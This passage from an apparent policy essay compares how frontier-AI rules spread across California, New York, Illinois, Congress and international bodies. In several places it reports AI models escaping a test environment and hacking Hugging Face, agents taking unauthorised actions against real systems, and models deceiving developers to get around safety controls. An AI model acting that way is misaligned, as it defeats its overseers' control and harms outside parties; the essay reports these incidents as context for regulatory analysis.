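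California settled on a milder law before New York did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. If he had signed SB 1047, other states would have had a stricter law to copy, though they might have found it too controversial.

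Illinois is a partial exception because it adopted the audits that SB 1047 had proposed and New York had dropped. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the Illinois law faced a fierce lobbying campaign, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. Both companies were already subject to California's law, so a similar law in Illinois would have cost them less than it cost developers with no framework. This is roughly what Vogel's theory predicts, although the companies may also have supported audits for other reasons or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

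The consensus on moderate rules can also shift. Requirements for outside audits looked too strict for California in 2024 and for New York in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 Illinois had adopted an audit requirement and members of both parties in Congress had proposed another.

### California considers going further

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack and that the company disclosed it voluntarily.

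The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without triggering a report, if it injures nobody and the deception rule does not apply.

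In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

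OpenAI had good reason to want such a rule by then. It had already disclosed its own incident and suffered the bad publicity, and a legal duty would make competitors disclose similar incidents. The timing suggests that the hack influenced OpenAI's request more than the cost of complying with SB 53 did, since that law had been in force since January. OpenAI was also asking for much less than safety standards set by the state.

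In September Newsom issued an executive order in which he assembled a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help build an auditing profession, but neither requires an annual audit, as Illinois law does.

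*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) then set out the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and release. Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, known as recursive self-improvement.

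| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports (SB 53) | Law, in force |
| Framework for independent assessors (SB 813) | Law, agencies are setting it up |
| Register of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law, agencies are setting it up |
| Wider incident reporting | Proposed by OpenAI and by the November recommendations, in different forms |
| Safety standards set by the state | Recommendation |
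| Compulsory outside testing throughout development | Recommendation |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommendation |
| Limits on AI that designs its successors | Recommendation |

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what to do with the recommendations. These would take California's rules well beyond those of the other states and revive outside checks and the ability to shut models down, two ideas from the bill Newsom vetoed. Companies would also find it much harder to comply by just publishing what they already do.

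Limits on AI that designs its successors would depend heavily on where the companies are, because this work takes place inside laboratories, before there is a product to bar from the Californian market. A strict limit could slow a company's research while its competitors elsewhere continued, giving it a stronger reason to leave California than SB 53 does. California could reduce that risk by also barring models developed without such limits, but it would then have to find out how laboratories in other states or countries had built them.

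### The contest with Washington

President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). He directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot override them himself. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

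Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted nearly 1,200 state bills on AI and 150 laws by July 2026, most of them on subjects other than frontier safety.

Supporters of a single federal law point to experience with other digital technologies. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues for the Cato Institute that this experience shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier-AI laws, because only three states have frontier laws, they use the same threshold and nearly the same framework, and their main duties don't apply to start-ups with revenue below $500 million. The differences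 between the three laws could still grow if California adopts its November recommendations.

SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It lets developers report incidents under a federal rule instead if state officials find that rule at least as strict, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Unlike the state vehicle rules whose waivers were cancelled, SB 53 needs no federal permission, so its opponents need Congress to pass a new law or a court to strike it down.

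Three proposals in Congress in 2026 would have displaced state rules. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Effect on the states |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June) | Published frameworks, incident reports and an outside audit every six months | Blocks laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, overseen by a new federal official | Blocks state rules on the catastrophic risks it covers |
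| Senate draft (September) | A duty to take care to prevent harm, and federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

The June draft, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, borrowed heavily from the state laws it would have displaced. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three focus on how companies develop frontier models. The draft left states free to regulate what happens after a model's release, but such rules are hard to separate from rules on development. For example, it might have allowed a law on how companies offer a chatbot but blocked one that required them to train the model differently.

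Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law, leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft.

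Despite the bill's narrower wording, its sponsors' own summary lists the Californian, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those it would displace, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The essay also criticises the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident to the federal government, but the bill itself would not protect them from being fired for it.

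The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. An escape like the one in July would therefore be more likely to trigger a report under the federal bill than under SB 53.

The Senate draft would go further than either House proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, which none of the three states can do. Like the House proposals, the draft would also override state AI laws.

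### A minimum or a maximum

States can add to a federal law that sets a minimum standard, but not to one that sets a maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The deadline for reporting incidents shows the difference between a federal minimum standard and a federal maximum. The June draft allowed developers 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. As a minimum, the federal rule would have left the 72-hour deadlines in place, and developers would probably have met them for every serious incident. As a maximum, it would have given them 12 more days, even in states that had chosen a shorter deadline.

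A federal maximum can nevertheless raise standards at first. The June draft would have required audits of large developers across the country every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. People in the 47 states without a frontier law would gain legal protection that does not depend on what California or New York decides. The disadvantage would appear later, if new dangers emerged and Congress was slow to respond. California produced detailed recommendations less than four months after the July hack, but under a federal maximum it might have had no power to carry them out.

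Congress would also lose a source of evidence. Its 2026 proposals copied ideas that states had tried or debated, much as federal car rules drew on California's experience. If a federal law displaced the Illinois audits before 2028, nobody would learn whether they worked. Congress avoided this problem with cars for decades by letting California exceed the federal limits and letting other states adopt California's rules. A frontier-AI law could similarly let states keep or adopt stronger rules, but companies would not get the single standard they want.

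The choice also matters outside the United States. American states cannot conclude treaties, so the federal government would have to negotiate an international minimum for frontier AI, and it could do so more easily with a domestic law to build on. But a low federal maximum could weaken an agreement, since the federal government would have little reason to accept international duties that it had forbidden states to impose.

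The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until a federal law passes, the three state laws remain the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers.

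## What the cases share and whether frontier AI fits the pattern

The eight cases differ most in how cheaply firms could treat markets separately and in how other governments reacted.

| Case | Kind of rule | Treating markets separately | Escaping by moving | Threats from other governments | Agreed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Product | Expensive for engines, cheaper for catalytic converters | Hard | Few abroad, but Congress cancelled California's newest rules | None worldwide |
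| Hazardous substances and chemicals | Product limits and data duties | Expensive for solder, cheap for data | Hard | Few | None of similar scope |
| Personal data | Process | Cheap | Hard for users, easy for contracts | Few until recently | An older, weaker treaty |
| Oil tankers | Product | Expensive for new ships, cheap for old ones | Easy for registration, hard for destination | Few | Yes, about as strict |
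| Carbon charges | Process | Cheap | Hard | Strong | For flights, much weaker |
| Company charters | Process | Cheap | Very easy | None, but rival states undercut | None |
| Corporate tax | Process | Cheap | Easy for profits, harder for factories | Strong, from the United States | Yes, with an American exemption |
| Labour rules | Process | Cheap | Possible for some factories | Few | Older treaties, weakly enforced |

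Firms changed what they sold in other countries mainly where making a second version was expensive, as with engines, solder and new ships. This is largely why product rules spread better than process rules. Standards fell where firms could escape a rule and keep their customers. The strongest threats came when a government tried to collect money from foreign firms.

Car and electronics rules spread widely without an agreed international minimum, because governments could copy them one at a time. Governments did agree on minimums for tankers, flights and corporate tax, where they could enforce them against a foreign firm through something it could not easily move, such as its access to a port or a subsidiary. The tanker agreement, which the United States had asked for, was strict. The other two were weaker, or exempted American companies, after the United States objected. Eight well-known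 cases can't show how much each feature contributes, but they suggest what to look for in frontier AI.

Most frontier-AI rules are process rules, since they govern how a company trains, tests and secures a model. Using a cleaner furnace doesn't change the steel, but a rule on training can change the AI product, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests differs from other models wherever people use it.

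### Which AI duties are hard to divide

The table applies the earlier cost inequality to three duties for a hypothetical developer with 200 million users in strict markets and 800 million elsewhere. The recurring-cost figures are invented.

| Duty | Extra cost of applying it everywhere | Cost of treating markets separately | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse help with biological weapons | $40 million a year (5 cents per user in lost sales) | $300 million a year for a second model | One model everywhere |
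| Run an extra filter on every answer | $200 million a year (25 cents per user) | $10 million a year for a regional switch | Filter only in strict markets |
| Wait three months before release | $300 million in delayed sales | Almost nothing | Release elsewhere first |

The first two results would hold even if the figures were far off. The company would keep a single model until lost sales reached 37.5 cents per user, and it would extend the filter to everyone only if the filter cost less than 1.25 cents per user.

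The cost of a second model is the least certain number. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changing a fundamental feature early in development, so that a company has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Developers usually add refusals late, after the most expensive stage of training, so they could create a second version for much less than the cost of a whole new model. They would still have to test and secure both versions. If the second model cost $50 million a year, keeping a single model would still be slightly cheaper.

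Pre-release testing combines two of these duties. A company that tests a model for Europe can use the results everywhere, but it can release the model elsewhere before finishing the European paperwork. A company can usually turn labels and watermarks on or off by region, as it can with filters, although Anthropic's text watermark was an exception.

Schwab and colleagues report Harvard researcher Joel Christoph's argument that European requirements could shape frontier models themselves only if regulators specify them early enough. If regulators set a requirement after training, a company is more likely to add a filter or an extra document, which it can use only in Europe.

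### What market access cannot reach

The threat of exclusion from a market works only on companies that want to sell there. Until recently, it was safe to assume that developers would want to sell their best models. In November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reporting that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

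Unlike other firms, AI developers can benefit from a product without releasing it. A carmaker earns nothing from a car it doesn't sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code, do research and build the next model. Strict conditions on release, though meant to protect the public, make internal use more attractive and could leave the most capable models with the least supervision.

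Models that companies keep internal can still harm outsiders. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, the duties on model developers should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the Union. Some insiders suggest selling specialised products for fields such as science and mathematics while keeping the model inside the company. Selling such products would probably bring the model back under the Act, but using the model only for research might not.

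Open-weight models are files that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A developer that gives them away has little revenue for a regulator to threaten, and nobody can recall the copies. Since everyone downloads the same file, any safeguards in it reach every country, but users with some skill can remove them. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. The committee therefore expects systems built outside Britain to become widely embedded in the British economy.

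Governments can still regulate the businesses that use such models. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on this. Such rules may protect their residents, but they give foreign developers little reason to change their models.

Strict markets also have little influence over developers that sell mostly elsewhere. A developer whose customers are mainly in China has as little reason to follow European or Californian rules as American carmakers had to follow the European directive on scrapped cars.

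A government can do much more when the developer works in its territory. It can inspect the laboratory, set conditions for training and forbid the company to release a dangerous model. California can demand regular reports on internal models because the companies are there. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues write that other governments face companies they "cannot license or tax". Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, gets access to them only because developers cooperate.

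Rules based on where a laboratory is located bind only local laboratories, which gives a government reason to fear that it is holding back its own companies while foreign rivals continue. Rules based on market access do not put local firms at a disadvantage in that market, because they bind foreign and domestic sellers alike.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

American companies and officials worry more about China than about any other foreign rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants democratic countries to slow down, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Despite the rivalry, the White House took steps in September 2026 towards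 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Companies also consider what their rivals do when setting safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

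Clauses like these can spread low standards between companies without any government changing a law. If several developers have them, one careless release gives them all a reason to lower their standards. Laws that require companies to publish their safety frameworks make such changes visible but do not forbid them. These clauses also support the case for a common rule, because a developer that lowers its standards only when its rivals do should have no reason to do so if the law holds them all to the same standard.

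Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. He says that when recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", a phrase this field otherwise uses for governments. The evidence is his own account of his company. He also admits that staying ahead gives a company more influence on its rivals but speeds up the whole field. By September he had concluded that developers should improve their models more slowly, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

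Both companies now ask for common rules. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure it during training, so the limits could cover models that are never sold. But developers would all have to measure it on the same text and let someone outside the company check the result. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

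The companies making these requests resemble the tanker owners who had already ordered double hulls. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators, so a law requiring them everywhere would cost it less than it would cost a rival with none. A limit on the pace of development, however, would restrict the companies that propose it at least as much as those behind them, though a leader might welcome a limit that stops others from catching up. How hard the companies lobby for a specific bill will be better evidence of their motives than their essays.

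So far, the companies' joint commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had gathered people from the industry (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Such promises may prepare companies for a law, but a company under pressure from a rival can drop them, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

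### Chinese rules and models

Standards could also spread from China. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that Europe was more likely than the United States or China to influence AI rules elsewhere. But they also thought Chinese rules could spread if Chinese companies carried them abroad in their exports, or if governments that share the Communist Party's aims copied them.

Downloadable models have made the export route more plausible. Since August 2023 China has required the output of public AI services to respect official values. The rules cover services for people in mainland China, so a company could legally offer a freer version abroad. But restrictions trained into a model are hard to limit to one market, just as safety training is. Some of DeepSeek's models have refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square even when people ran them on their own computers outside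 China. Other developers have retrained such models to remove the refusals, so people with the right skills can easily reverse this kind of spread.

Chinese models spread to other countries more readily than the Chinese law that governs their developers. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model gets whatever safeguards and restrictions the developer included, but has no duty to keep them. If cheap Chinese models have weaker protection against misuse than their American competitors, their popularity could lower the standard most users get, even while more governments pass AI laws. Competition from these models also makes it harder for governments with strict rules to impose expensive duties on the companies that comply.

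Chinese influence on other countries' laws is harder to judge. A country that now requires labels on AI-generated content, for example, may be following China, Europe or neither. The wording of the law and the advice its drafters received would be better evidence of influence than the labelling requirement alone.

### From national rules to an agreed minimum

Technical standards are the least political way to establish an international minimum. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that the European Union could have more influence through its reporting requirements than through its prohibitions. He proposes a common format for safety reports, which would state the model version tested, the evaluators' level of access, their methods and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the tests were good enough without repeating them.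 Without a common format, the developer might have to prepare five different sets of documents.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Christoph wants to make the European version so cheap to reuse that nobody makes another. This could spread documentation that companies would otherwise provide only in Europe. But his plan deliberately lets each government set its own level of safety, so it would make models easier to compare but not safer. Governments also define the dangers differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no direct European counterparts to California's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

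Public institutes that test AI are working on common methods. Their international network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks, explore joint evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Evidence from Holzinger and colleagues on environmental policy suggests that such contacts matter.

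The institutes have produced useful evidence. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined can act on their findings. An institute can tell a government that a model is dangerous, but the government needs a law that lets it respond.

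The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but its general principles are a poor basis for minimum standards for frontier models. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped to negotiate it, including the United States but no African country. China took no part. The treaty needed only five ratifications to take effect, so it can operate without the countries where companies build frontier models.

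A campaign for international "red lines" is more ambitious. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to allow. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026, and existing national laws offer little basis for one. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities. A ban on a use usually takes effect only after someone has misused the system. Officials would also find it much harder to check a model for a forbidden capability than to check a ship for a double hull, because testing may not reveal everything the model can do.

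Britain hopes to make progress in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Its proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the effort needs American and Chinese support, as Drezner's theory would predict. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so a compact would depend on national legislation.

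Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the tanker case, the American law came first and other governments had to deal with it. If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have no frontier-AI law to fall back on. The parliamentary committee wants domestic legislation as well, including powers to examine models and halt dangerous ones, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention.

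Poorer countries may ask for something in return for joining. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how most of these countries have had little part in writing the leading AI frameworks, which can suit their economies and regulators poorly. The African Union's strategy, for example, lists electronic waste and data centres' demand for water among the risks of AI. Many governments also care more about getting access to computing power and skills than about limiting frontier models. An agreement confined to catastrophic risks would be quicker to negotiate but would offer these governments less.

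Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Wilkinson and others at Chatham House that binding cooperation on AI will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. The tanker rules closely fit this description because they followed the Exxon Valdez, Erika and Prestige disasters and went through the International Maritime Organization. AI has had cross-border incidents but no comparable organisation.

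### Whether a first agreement would be raised

An early agreement on AI would probably be modest, and past cases are mixed on whether modest agreements lead to stricter rules. Governments tightened the tanker treaty twice, but the stronger version of the data-protection treaty stalled, and airlines now cite CORSIA, the worldwide carbon scheme for flights, to argue against stricter European rules.

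The tanker treaty benefited from new accidents that kept exposing its weaknesses, the European Union's credible threat to act alone, and a rule that amendments took effect unless governments objected. CORSIA would lose outside pressure like the EU's if it became the only scheme for international flights, as some of its supporters want. An AI agreement that stopped its members from setting stricter rules would create the same problem internationally as a federal maximum would for American states.

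The brief history of American AI laws suggests that a modest rule need not end debate about stricter ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed its transparency law, and California's own experts soon recommended much stricter rules. But conditions favoured further regulation, because states were free to act and alarming incidents kept coming to light.

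An international agreement would be slower to change, and a government that disliked it could block amendments. The chances of its standards being raised later would therefore depend partly on what it contained. If members had to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models, governments that wanted tighter rules would have evidence to support their case. An agreement of principles alone would give them much less evidence.
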